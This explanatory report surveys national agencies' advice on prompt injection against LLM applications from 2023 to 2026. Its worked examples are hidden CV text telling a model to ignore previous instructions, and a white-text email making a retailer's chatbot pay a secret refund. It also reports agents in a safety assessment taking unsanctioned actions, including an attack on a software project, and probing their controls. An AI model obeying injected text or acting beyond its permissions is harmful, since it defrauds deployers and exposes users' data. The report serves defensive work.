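# Government cybersecurity guidance on prompt injection: what agencies advise and how well it is supported

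## What prompt injection is and who advises on it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), the text-predicting AI model inside a chatbot. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the application follows them even though the attacker has no authority to give them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Since 2023, national cybersecurity agencies, including those of the UK, Germany, France, the US and Australia, have published advice on reducing the risk. Their advice is mostly for deployers, the organisations that put an LLM application into use, whether they built it or bought it. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals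 are developing tools for these attacks.

### How an application assembles the prompt

Someone who types a question into a company's chatbot sees only that question go in, but the model receives a longer text, called the prompt, which the application's software builds before each reply. The prompt usually starts with the deployer's instructions (the "system prompt"), which state what the chatbot is for, what tone to take and what to refuse. The conversation so far comes next, followed by the user's latest message.

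Many applications also add documents to the user's query. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, describes the usual arrangement in *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024). A database holds an index of documents from the organisation's own files or from partners. The application searches it for passages relevant to the query and attaches them before sending the query to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

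The model then continues the whole text, one word or part of a word at a time. Markers can show where the deployer's instructions end and a customer's message begins, but the markers are also text, and current models do not enforce the boundary.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's application that uses an LLM to screen CVs. The application instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. A candidate can attack it without breaking into any system, by submitting a CV with hidden text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The text could be white on a white page, where a human reader would miss it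 but the software that extracts the text would still pick it up, because it ignores colour. If the attack works, the model treats the candidate's text as an instruction from the recruiter.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The CV attack is an *indirect* prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in content that the application reads. The attacker doesn't need to use the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They found that instructions hidden from visitors on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. They wrote that an attacker could also email an assistant that processes incoming mail, hide text in an image, or get people to copy a passage from a website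 and paste it into the chatbot. A short injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else.

In a *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines it as a case where the main user supplies instructions that the software appends to higher-trust ones, such as the system prompt. In an indirect injection, NIST notes, the attacker is a third party and the main user is often harmed. A deployer can require logins and close the accounts of users who misbehave, but neither measure works against a third party who puts instructions in a web page or an email.

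A *jailbreak*, by contrast, is input a user uses to make a model break its own content rules, for instance by producing text that its developer trained it to refuse. It needs no deployer or application. Willison (2024) complained that people keep confusing the two terms. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined a developer's trusted text to untrusted text from someone else. The techniques overlap, and NIST observes that an attacker may use a jailbreak in an indirect prompt injection to displace the system prompt.

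Official documents have not consistently distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, an August 2023 post by Martin R on the NCSC's site, describes prompt injection as a user creating input that makes a model behave in an unintended way, including by generating offensive content. That definition includes jailbreaks but doesn't obviously cover the CV example. Guidance that ASD's ACSC, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, wrote with agencies from ten other countries treats jailbreaking as a result of prompt injection. Its case study is the "Do Anything Now" prompt, which ChatGPT users wrote to make the model play a character free of its usual restrictions. By Willison's test, that is a jailbreak and not prompt injection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison made the same objection to an earlier edition of NIST's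 taxonomy. The 2025 edition places both under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks", and defines a jailbreak as an attack that aims to get round restrictions on output.

The distinction matters because the two problems call for different measures. A filter that catches offensive replies helps against a user who wants to embarrass the company, but not against an attacker who emails a polite request for someone else's money.

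### From answering to acting

The damage an injection can do depends largely on what the deployer has connected to the model. A chatbot that only answers questions can, at worst, give a bad answer or reveal its instructions. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (2023), David C cites a case in which a hostile user coaxed an organisation's chatbot into making upsetting or embarrassing statements, which soon appeared on social media, and he rates this a small reputational risk.

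Retrieval lets outsiders' text reach the model, and the application may hold information worth stealing. An injected web page can make an assistant misreport a document, leave out a source or recommend a scam site, and Greshake and colleagues worried that users would believe the output because the assistant sounds authoritative. Injected text can also leak data. In one method that NIST describes, it gets the model to request a web address the attacker controls with the user's private information attached, which sends that information to the attacker's server. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, warns that internal systems are exposed as well as public chatbots, and gives instructions hidden in email attachments as one form of attack.

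A larger change comes from giving the model tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as search a database, send an email or issue a refund. The model still only produces text. It writes the function's name and inputs in an agreed format, and the deployer's software runs the function and adds the result to the next prompt. An agent is an application that repeats this loop, choosing and carrying out a series of calls with little human direction.

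In a 2023 post, David C imagined a bank whose assistant answers questions about an account and can also move money. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in its reference field. When the customer later asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the planted text among the transactions and sends the customer's money to the attacker. Martin R reported a real case from the same year, in which a researcher used direct injection against MathGPT, an application that turned users' questions into code and ran it to do mathematics. The researcher got into the system hosting the application, extracted a secret key, and then disclosed the flaw.

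By 2025 David C had turned the point into a rule for estimating damage. If a system calls tools based on a model's output, its deployer should assume that an attacker could do as much damage as they could with direct access to those tools. Security engineers have an older name for such a program, a *confused deputy*, which means a program that someone tricks into using privileges they don't have themselves.

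Tools can also help an attack spread. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an assistant able to read and send email could pass an injection on to the next inbox, as a computer worm does. ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies gave a simpler example in their guidance on AI agents, in which a hidden prompt in a phishing email gets an inbox-monitoring agent to download malware. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May.

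### A retailer's support chatbot

Suppose an online retailer of kitchen equipment uses an LLM chatbot for customer support. The chatbot talks to customers on the website and answers emails to the support inbox without waiting for a member of staff. It has tools to look up any order by its number or the customer's email address, send email, and refund all or part of an order to the card used to pay for it. The retailer's instructions to the model allow a refund only when the order record shows that the warehouse has received the returned goods. The refund tool checks only that the order exists and that the amount is no more than the customer paid, not whether the goods have been returned.

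| What enters the prompt | What it contains | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's instructions | Tone, returns policy, the rule on refunds | The retailer |
| Chat messages | Questions and complaints | Anyone who opens the website |
| Emails and attachments | The same, plus photographs and receipts | Anyone with the support address |
| Product pages | Descriptions, prices, customer reviews | The retailer, and customers in the reviews |
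| Order records | Names, addresses, purchases, return status, delivery notes | The retailer's systems, and customers in the delivery notes |

The last two rows are easy to overlook because the retailer owns the product pages and the order database, but both contain text written by strangers. A delivery note is untrusted content even when it comes from the company's own database, like the transaction reference in the bank example.

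In the attack, a customer buys an espresso machine for £340 and receives it. A week later, they email support to ask whether the shop sells descaling tablets. Below the question, in white text on a white background, is a paragraph that looks like a note from the returns department. According to the note, the warehouse has received and inspected the machine, the order record is out of date, and the assistant should refund the full £340 and then answer the question about tablets without mentioning the refund.

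The retailer's software extracts the text of the email, including the hidden paragraph, and adds it to the prompt below the retailer's instructions. If the injection succeeds, the model writes a call to the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The tool confirms that the order is real and the amount is permitted, then pays the refund. The customer gets a friendly reply about descaling tablets and keeps the machine. The refund looks like any other chatbot refund in the retailer's log.

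A well-trained model might ignore this note, but the attacker can reword it and try again from another address for almost nothing, and each successful attempt costs the retailer £340. In a variant aimed at the look-up and email tools, the attacker would ask for another customer's name and home address.

The same paragraph would be a direct injection if the customer typed it into the chat window. Sent by email, it is an indirect injection, because the chatbot handles the inbox on the retailer's behalf and the sender is an outsider. The case is close to the border, since the sender is also a customer. Guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners includes a similar scenario, in which an agentic system sorts customer support tickets. An attacker gets in through a compromised scheduling component, without needing a deceptive message, and moves from the ticket-sorting system to neighbouring agents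 that handle billing and refunds.

### Advice, standards and law

A national cybersecurity agency is a government body that helps the rest of the country defend its computer systems. The NCSC, founded in 2016, says it publishes guidance for businesses, public bodies and individuals, helps victims of attacks limit the harm and recover, and works with allied countries to understand threats. It is part of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence service. Australia's and Canada's centres are also part of signals intelligence agencies, while Germany's BSI, France's ANSSI and CISA in the US are civilian bodies. NIST is a measurement and standards institute with no role in running a country's cyber defence, but its definitions appear in the other agencies' documents.

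Most of what these bodies publish on prompt injection is voluntary advice, with no promise that it will work. ANSSI offers its recommendations "as is", says it cannot guarantee that they apply directly to a given system, and tells readers to have their own IT or security managers validate them first. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the ten practices NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency listed in October 2026 for incidents with rogue AI agents are also voluntary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC describes its August 2026 post on AI agents as an interim measure that formal guidance will replace.

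Advice can be strongly worded without being binding. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian edition of the six-agency guidance, tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A retailer that took this literally would probably not let a chatbot pay refunds unsupervised, but ignoring the advice would not in itself break any rule.

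A technical standard is more exact. It is a numbered list of requirements that a standards body has agreed on, worded so that someone can check whether a product meets them. The most relevant one here is TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI systems from the European standards body ETSI. David C arranged his advice on prompt injection to match it. Standards are usually voluntary too, but they can become binding. For example, if the retailer buys its chatbot from a supplier, it can write the standard into the contract, and a supplier that falls short is then in breach.

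ASD's ACSC and its ten partner countries wrote that few regulations exist to ensure that AI systems are secure, and gave this as a reason for organisations to weigh the risks themselves. More general laws are still binding. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it with measures appropriate to the risk, with no exception for data that leaks through a chatbot. If the espresso buyer's next email extracts a stranger's home address, the retailer may have to explain to a regulator what precautions it took, and the regulator can consider what the agencies had advised.

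## The advisories from 2023 to 2026

The agencies' advice changed a good deal in three years. In 2023 they were explaining to software builders that prompt injection existed. By 2026 they were telling organisations which jobs to keep away from AI agents, and some of their newest advice concerns agents that misbehave with no attacker involved.

### First warnings, 2023

BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) is the English translation of a cybersecurity warning that the German agency issued on 18 July 2023, five months after Greshake and colleagues described the attack. Unlike most such warnings, which concern a flaw in a particular product, it came with no update to install, because BSI regarded the problem as an "intrinsic vulnerability" of any application with an LLM built into it. BSI asked companies that add an LLM to an application to carry out a systematic risk analysis and to assess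 indirect prompt injection explicitly.

That request comes from an account by CISPA, the German research centre where several of Greshake's co-authors worked. The researchers published their findings in February 2023 and reported them to vendors such as OpenAI and Microsoft, which could not fully fix the flaws. BSI responded with a position paper on language models for industry and public authorities and, in July, the warning.

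The UK's NCSC followed on 30 August 2023 with two blog posts signed by members of its staff. Martin R's post argued that established security principles still apply to machine learning. David C's advised organisations building services on LLMs to treat the technology like a product still in beta testing. The Record's *UK cyber agency warns of potentially fundamental flaw in AI technology* noted that, until then, most security concerns about ChatGPT had centred on its fluent writing, which criminals could use for fraudulent emails. The NCSC was now worried about the software that legitimate companies were building. It suggested that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", as Malwarebytes recalled in *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). A blog post carries less weight than formal guidance, but an agency can publish one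 quickly and revise its view later, as the NCSC did with this comparison.

The first multinational text, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, was published on 27 November 2023. The NCSC and CISA led the work, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed it, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore but not China or India. The guidelines are for providers, meaning organisations that build an AI system or assemble one from other companies' models and services. They mention prompt injection only briefly, as one example of an attack on machine learning, alongside the poisoning of training data. The new element was a division of responsibility in which the agencies expected providers to answer for the security of customers further down the supply chain, and to tell those customers about any risk the provider could not remove.

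### Guides for deployers, 2024

In January 2024, ASD's ACSC and agencies from ten other countries published *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, whose case study of prompt injection is really a jailbreak. The guidance is for organisations that use AI, whether they run the system themselves or a supplier hosts it, so buyers can apply it more easily than the guidelines published two months earlier.

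The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* on 15 April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is for organisations that run a model someone else developed on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially if they expect capable attackers. The agencies state that it does not apply to organisations that only use an AI system deployed by someone else, which would exclude the kitchen retailer if it rents its chatbot as an online service. Much of the advice is about securing the servers and the model itself, and prompt injection is a minor topic.

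ANSSI published its guide to generative AI in French the same month, and an English translation followed. Its 35 recommendations to public bodies and companies cover a system from training to daily use. The guide gives more attention than the earlier advisories to the links between a chatbot and an organisation's other applications. It recommends regularly reviewing what rights a generative AI tool has over those applications, which a buyer can do as easily as a builder.

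In October 2024, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* for the owners of such systems, with a companion guide of possible measures. A year later, it released a draft addendum on AI agents for comment. Both are voluntary. Japan's agencies contributed to the joint texts of November 2023 and January 2024, and South Korea's agencies contributed to the November 2023 text.

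### From a code of practice to a European Standard, 2025

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, set requirements, whereas the earlier texts had offered advice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology developed it with the NCSC. The code divides 13 principles into provisions and assigns these to developers, system operators or "data custodians", the people who control the data a system uses. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The code is voluntary, so its requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. The government cited indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software and justify a separate code.

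The government meant the code to become the basis of an international standard. ETSI published TS 104 223, with the same 13 principles, in April 2025 and has since turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which has a higher status. A technical specification (TS) needs only the approval of the responsible ETSI committee, whereas national standards bodies vote on a European Standard and must then adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. David C cited the TS in December 2025, but a retailer drafting a contract today would do better to cite the EN.

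ANSSI and BSI also published a joint paper for IT professionals on LLMs and "zero trust" in 2025, though ANSSI's page for it, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), is dated 12 May 2026. Zero trust is a security approach in which the system checks each request, and no user or component gets access just for being inside the organisation's network. ANSSI summarises the main advice as limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions. Applied to an LLM, zero trust means that the rest of the system should not trust any of the model's output without checking it, even when the deployer installed the model itself.

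BSI returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, which it published alone. An evasion attack works through the input to a trained model rather than by tampering with its training, so the term covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks. The document offers a catalogue of countermeasures to developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that operate pre-trained models. In 2023, BSI had asked such readers to analyse the risk.

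David C's post of 8 December 2025, for cyber security professionals, withdrew the 2023 comparison of prompt injection to SQL injection. He had found that people with experience in web security often assumed the two were conceptually similar, and he now thought the comparison dangerous because it leads people to choose poor defences. He still expected a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if companies put generative AI into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them, and better defaults came only after a decade of compromises and data leaks. He also went further than the NCSC's earlier posts by advising that an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

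### Agents, 2026

Six agencies from the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*: ASD's ACSC from Australia, CISA and the NSA from the US, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this was the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI. CISA announced it on 1 May 2026, while the press release from NSA (2026) is dated 30 April.

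The agencies wrote the guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and labelled each group of recommendations with its main audience. The design recommendations are mostly for developers, those on development for developers and vendors, and those on deployment and operation for vendors and operators. The agencies differ slightly on how small an organisation the guidance suits. The page by ASD's ACSC (2026) lists large organisations, infrastructure and government. The NCSC's summary, which New Business reposted, is for anyone involved in designing, developing, deploying or operating agents, which would include very small businesses. In that summary, the NCSC warned about excessively broad access and about actions that happen faster than people can review them, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reported.

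This guidance stood out for its caution about adopting agents at all. The agencies advised restricting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and asked organisations to consider other ways of dealing with repetitive work, including dropping a process that has little value. For the retailer, one alternative would be an ordinary returns form that triggers the refund when the warehouse scans the parcel, with no language model involved. According to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, the agencies' central message was that agents do not need a new security discipline and should be covered by the frameworks that organisations already use.

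The phrase "most persistent and difficult-to-fix" does not appear in this guidance, although some secondary reports say the guidance describes prompt injection that way. The agencies name prompt injection five times in about 30 pages and never rank it against other threats. They introduce it as a weakness that agents inherit from LLMs, and later list it with jailbreaks and poisoned training data as a way to manipulate an agent. Their list of risks opens with excessive privileges, which they call "a key concern", and CISA's bulletin announcing the guidance does not mention prompt injection. The misquotation may have come from press commentary. CyberScoop, for example, added its own comment that prompt injection has been a lingering problem and that some companies admit it may never be solved. David C's post is an official source for that view. He wrote that there is "a good chance" prompt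 injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

On 20 May 2026, the NSA published an information sheet on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that AI applications use to connect to tools and other services. Earlier guidance covered models, applications or agents, while this sheet covered the connections between them. In its press release, the NSA (2026) described growing use of MCP in business, finance, legal work and software development, including for queries about personal data, and warned that gaps in the protocol's design and use had created significant security concerns. The sheet is for organisations that adopt MCP in production systems or where the stakes are high.

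Three weeks after recommending in the joint guidance that agents be managed within existing security frameworks, the NSA wrote that established defence strategies "do not adequately address" risks such as tools that a system calls on the fly or components that trust one another implicitly. The two positions are compatible, since the NSA still regarded authentication and input validation as necessary. But someone who read only the joint guidance could conclude that familiar controls are nearly enough, which the later document makes less plausible.

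Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) wrote its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) for chief information officers, security officers and senior IT managers in government departments, though it thinks the document is useful to management boards and other sectors too. Prompt injection comes first among its threat types. The assessment is meant to help a public body work out what it has to protect, and a separate set of guidelines contains the controls. NCSC-IE drew on the November 2023 guidelines, Singapore's guidelines, the ETSI standard and a survey of public bodies. Of the 77 people who received the survey, 12 replied, from eight departments and four agencies. More than 90% of respondents were concerned about staff using AI tools without approval, which would leave a security team with no chance to assess the risk of prompt injection.

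Unlike the other advisories, the NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026 responded to findings from a government-backed safety assessment. In July, researchers on the assessment had found 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, in which AI agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed attack on an open-source software project, as CIR Magazine reported in *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. The advice therefore focuses more on containing an agent that takes unsanctioned actions than on keeping an attacker's text away from it. The NCSC warned that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and asked operators to make sure they can halt an agent immediately. Many of the recommended controls would also limit a hijacked agent.

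ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, described the readership of this advice as designers and operators who build the environments in which agents run, in organisations of every size, including the public sector. The NCSC is preparing the promised formal guidance with partners, but it had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The newest official text is the US agencies' October list of practices for incidents with rogue agents.

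| Date | Issuer | Publication | Form | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | BSI | *Indirect Prompt Injections* | Cybersecurity warning | Companies adding LLMs to applications |
| 30 August 2023 | UK NCSC | Posts by Martin R and David C | Blog posts | Organisations building on AI and LLMs |
| 27 November 2023 | UK NCSC, CISA and partners (18 countries) | *Guidelines for secure AI system development* | Joint guidance | Providers of AI systems |
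| January 2024 | ASD's ACSC and partners (11 countries) | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | Joint guidance | Organisations that use AI |
| 15 April 2024 | NSA and six partners | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Joint information sheet | Organisations hosting a model developed elsewhere |
| April 2024 | ANSSI | *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* | Agency guide | Public bodies and companies |
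| October 2024 | Singapore's Cyber Security Agency | *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* | Agency guidelines | Owners of AI systems |
| 31 January 2025 | UK government | *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* | Voluntary code | Developers, operators, data custodians |
| April 2025, later revised | ETSI | TS 104 223, now EN 304 223 | Technical standard | Developers, operators, data custodians |
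| 2025 | ANSSI and BSI | *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* | Joint paper | IT professionals |
| November 2025 | BSI | *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* | Agency guide | Developers and IT managers |
| 8 December 2025 | UK NCSC (David C) | *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* | Blog post | Cyber security professionals |
| 1 May 2026 | ASD's ACSC and five partners | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Joint guidance | Developers, vendors and operators of agents |
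| 20 May 2026 | NSA | Paper on the Model Context Protocol | Information sheet | Organisations adopting MCP |
| 2026 | NCSC-IE | *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* | Risk assessment | Irish public bodies |
| 20 August 2026 | UK NCSC | Interim advice on agents | Blog post | Designers and operators of agents |

### Which texts bind anyone

A deployer does not break the law merely by ignoring the publications in the table. The six agencies' guidance on agents includes a disclaimer that the material is general, that nobody should rely on it in a particular case, and that the agencies accept no liability for resulting losses. CISA can issue binding operational directives, but only to civilian agencies of the US federal government, and none of the US texts above is one.

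NCSC-IE set out the EU laws that Irish public bodies have to meet. The most specific, the EU AI Act, requires "high-risk" AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Prompt injection fits that description closely, but the Act's definition of high risk leaves out many systems that an attacker would like to reach, such as a shop's support chatbot that can pay refunds. The definition does cover software that screens job applications, so the recruiter with the doctored CV would be using a high-risk system. The duty to build a resistant system falls mainly on the provider, while the organisation using it has to follow the provider's instructions and assign people to oversee it. The rules for high-risk systems are taking effect in stages.

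NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, requires organisations in critical sectors such as health, energy and finance to assess risks, take security measures and report incidents. It covers their AI systems as well as the rest of their IT. Ireland had not yet passed the Act that would bring the directive into national law when NCSC-IE wrote its assessment. The agency recommends that public bodies use CyFun, a tiered set of security controls, to meet their NIS2 obligations, and expects certification against it to be available in Ireland in 2027. A kitchen retailer would probably fall outside NIS2, so data protection law would be the main legal constraint on its chatbot.

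### What the buyer of a finished product can use

Much of the advice is for people who can change the software. A retailer that subscribes to a chatbot service cannot change how the service assembles its prompts, and it usually cannot choose or retrain the model. Customers may be able to do little about an attack like EchoLeak, which NCSC-IE used as a case study. In 2025, researchers found that an attacker could send someone an email containing instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer the user's question, it would gather private information from earlier chats and send it to the attacker's server. The user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, which customers could not have done themselves.

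A buyer has most influence before it signs a contract, and the six agencies note that operators can consult their advice on design and development when choosing a product. They recommend giving each agent only the permissions it needs, so the retailer could ask the supplier whether the refund tool can be switched off, or limited to £50, without disabling order look-up. The agencies also refer organisations that procure agents to CISA's work on software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product. Under the November 2023 guidelines, a provider should explain any risks it could not remove, so the retailer can reasonably ask for that explanation in writing. David C advises customers to be wary of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

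After buying the product, the retailer can still decide whether the chatbot reads the support inbox or only the website chat, which tools to connect and when a member of staff has to approve a payment. The six agencies insist that people, not the agent, should decide when approval is needed. The retailer can also review access rights regularly, as ANSSI advises, because permissions tend to accumulate. In August 2026 the NCSC added that organisations should not rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, so the retailer should set its own limits even when the supplier markets the product as secure.

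It is unclear how much of this a small business can manage. Even the Irish officials who answered NCSC-IE's survey asked for help with procurement and for a checklist of "must have" controls, and most of their organisations already had AI policies and basic controls. A rented chatbot may also offer few settings. If the supplier provides no approval step and no cap on refunds, the retailer can still decline to connect the refund tool.

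## Why agencies say prompt injection cannot be fully prevented

Security teams are used to flaws that someone eventually fixes. In his December 2025 post for the NCSC, David C argued that they should not count on a fix for prompt injection. His reasoning has four steps:

1. A current LLM takes in instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and all it does with the sequence is predict the next token.
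2. The complete cures for older injection flaws make the computer keep instructions and data apart.
3. The measures that developers apply to LLMs, such as detecting attacks, training models to favour instructions and marking which text is data, do not force a model to keep the two apart.
4. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

David C hedged the conclusion, calling it "very possible" in the body of the post and "a good chance" in the summary. The hedging is appropriate because steps 1 and 3 describe today's models, and someone might build a different kind. He was firmer about products already on sale, writing that prompt injection will remain a risk that no product or appliance can fully remove.

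### What a complete cure looks like

Suppose the kitchen retailer's website has a box where customers type their email address to see their orders. A careless programmer builds the database command by pasting the typed text between two quote marks:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'`

An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` into the box, and the database receives this:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`

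The attacker's first quote mark ends the email address, leaving it blank, and the rest of the text becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, every order meets the condition and the website shows them all. Ordinary users can trigger the same fault by accident. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), a post from Austria's computer emergency response team, gives the example of a restaurant called Fred's Pizza, whose apostrophe ends the name too early.

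A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, prevents SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?`, and sends the customer's text separately. The database determines the command's structure from the programmer's text alone, then uses the customer's text only as a value to look for. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database searches for a customer whose email address is `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks or predict how they will vary.

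LLMs have no such placeholder. The nearest thing is the markers that an application puts around a customer's email. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markers and role labels as useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

Step 2 oversimplifies some older flaws. Ordinary computers also keep programs and data in one shared memory, and in a buffer overflow an attacker supplies too much data, which spills into places where the processor treats it as code. CERT.at recounts that processors later let operating systems mark parts of memory as non-executable, and that attackers got round this by reusing code fragments already in memory. So engineers can add a separation to a technology that began without one, but attackers can still exploit the gaps if it is incomplete.

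### Earlier versions of the argument

BSI had reached much the same view by July 2023. Its warning attributed the "intrinsic vulnerability" to a weakness "of the current technology", which is hedged in the same way as David C's conclusion. BSI traced the problem to an ambiguity that LLMs have inherited from human language, in which people use text both to pass on information and to give orders.

BSI said it knew of no reliable, lasting countermeasure "that does not also significantly limit functionality". A deployer can therefore rule out some attacks by giving up functionality. For example, a chatbot that reads nothing written by outsiders is safe from indirect prompt injection, and one without a refund tool cannot pay a fraudulent refund.

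CERT.at published its account six days before David C's. In its example, a chief executive forwards a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this", meaning that the secretary should check whether it is genuine, but the secretary does what the email asks. CERT.at compared prompt injection with SQL injection at length and still concluded that there would be no simple solution, because it had not seen an equivalent of the prepared statement for LLMs. The comparison is dangerous only if people infer that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way.

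Malwarebytes credited the NCSC with likening prompt injection to SQL injection in 2023, but neither of the agency's two posts from that August did so. David C contrasted the two, writing that engineers understand SQL injection and see much less of it than they used to, whereas testing an LLM application may require methods closer to social engineering, the manipulation of people. Martin R did not mention SQL. The comparison appears in the headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, published by ThreatDown, Malwarebytes' own business brand. The December 2025 post was therefore correcting a comparison made by others, not one made by the NCSC. David C's main point had changed little since 2023, when he wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology".

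### The confusable deputy

David C suggested that defenders treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, the misuse of a trusted program's privileges, rather than as a form of code injection. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the insider is not in the IT group authorized to order that.

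If the deputy were an ordinary program, a programmer could fix this by making it check who sent the request and whether that person is allowed to delete logs. The check works because the request has one identifiable sender and names the action in a fixed format.

The retailer's chatbot is harder to fix. It reads the returns policy, a customer's email and some product reviews in a single prompt, and then requests a refund. The refund tool can identify the chatbot as the sender, but the request has no record of whose words led to it. Asking the model whose words it followed would not solve this, because the injection may also have affected its answer. For this reason David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable". He argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only make an attack on an LLM less likely or less damaging.

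Designers who see prompt injection as code injection will look for a better way to clean the input, but if they see the LLM as a confusable deputy, they will ask what it has the power to do. David C therefore wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, rules that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. CERT.at made the same recommendation and advised treating an LLM as "a very enthusiastic intern" who should not hold the keys.

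### Training models to rank instructions

One could reply to David C that a model can learn a distinction that its input format does not enforce. AI developers already train for this. OpenAI's models are meant to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the model provider's system message first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally the output of tools, such as a web page or a search result. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with everything above it. Under this scheme, a note in a retrieved document cannot override the retailer's rule on refunds.

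*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) found that this training works fairly well. The OpenAI researchers trained GPT-5-Mini on thousands of conflicts, each pairing a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, with a lower-ranking message designed to make the model break it. A second model wrote these messages, tested them on GPT-5-Mini and revised the ones that failed. A short program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the rule, because the model might have learned to fool an AI judge. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model would not simply learn to refuse.

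Across 16 sets of tests, the retrained model followed the hierarchy 94.1% of the time on average, up from 84.1%. Its score on OpenAI's internal collection of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. That collection was fixed, and people who could adapt their attacks did better. The researchers hired 127 people to attack the models on tasks like those in the training set. Those who succeeded at a given challenge shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, or 7.1% when a second model also checked its answers.

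Attacks on the retrained model succeeded in 0.4% of attempts. The tasks were unlike customer support, so this rate does not directly apply to the retailer's chatbot. If it did, an attacker would need to send about 250 emails on average to obtain one £340 refund, which a simple program could do.

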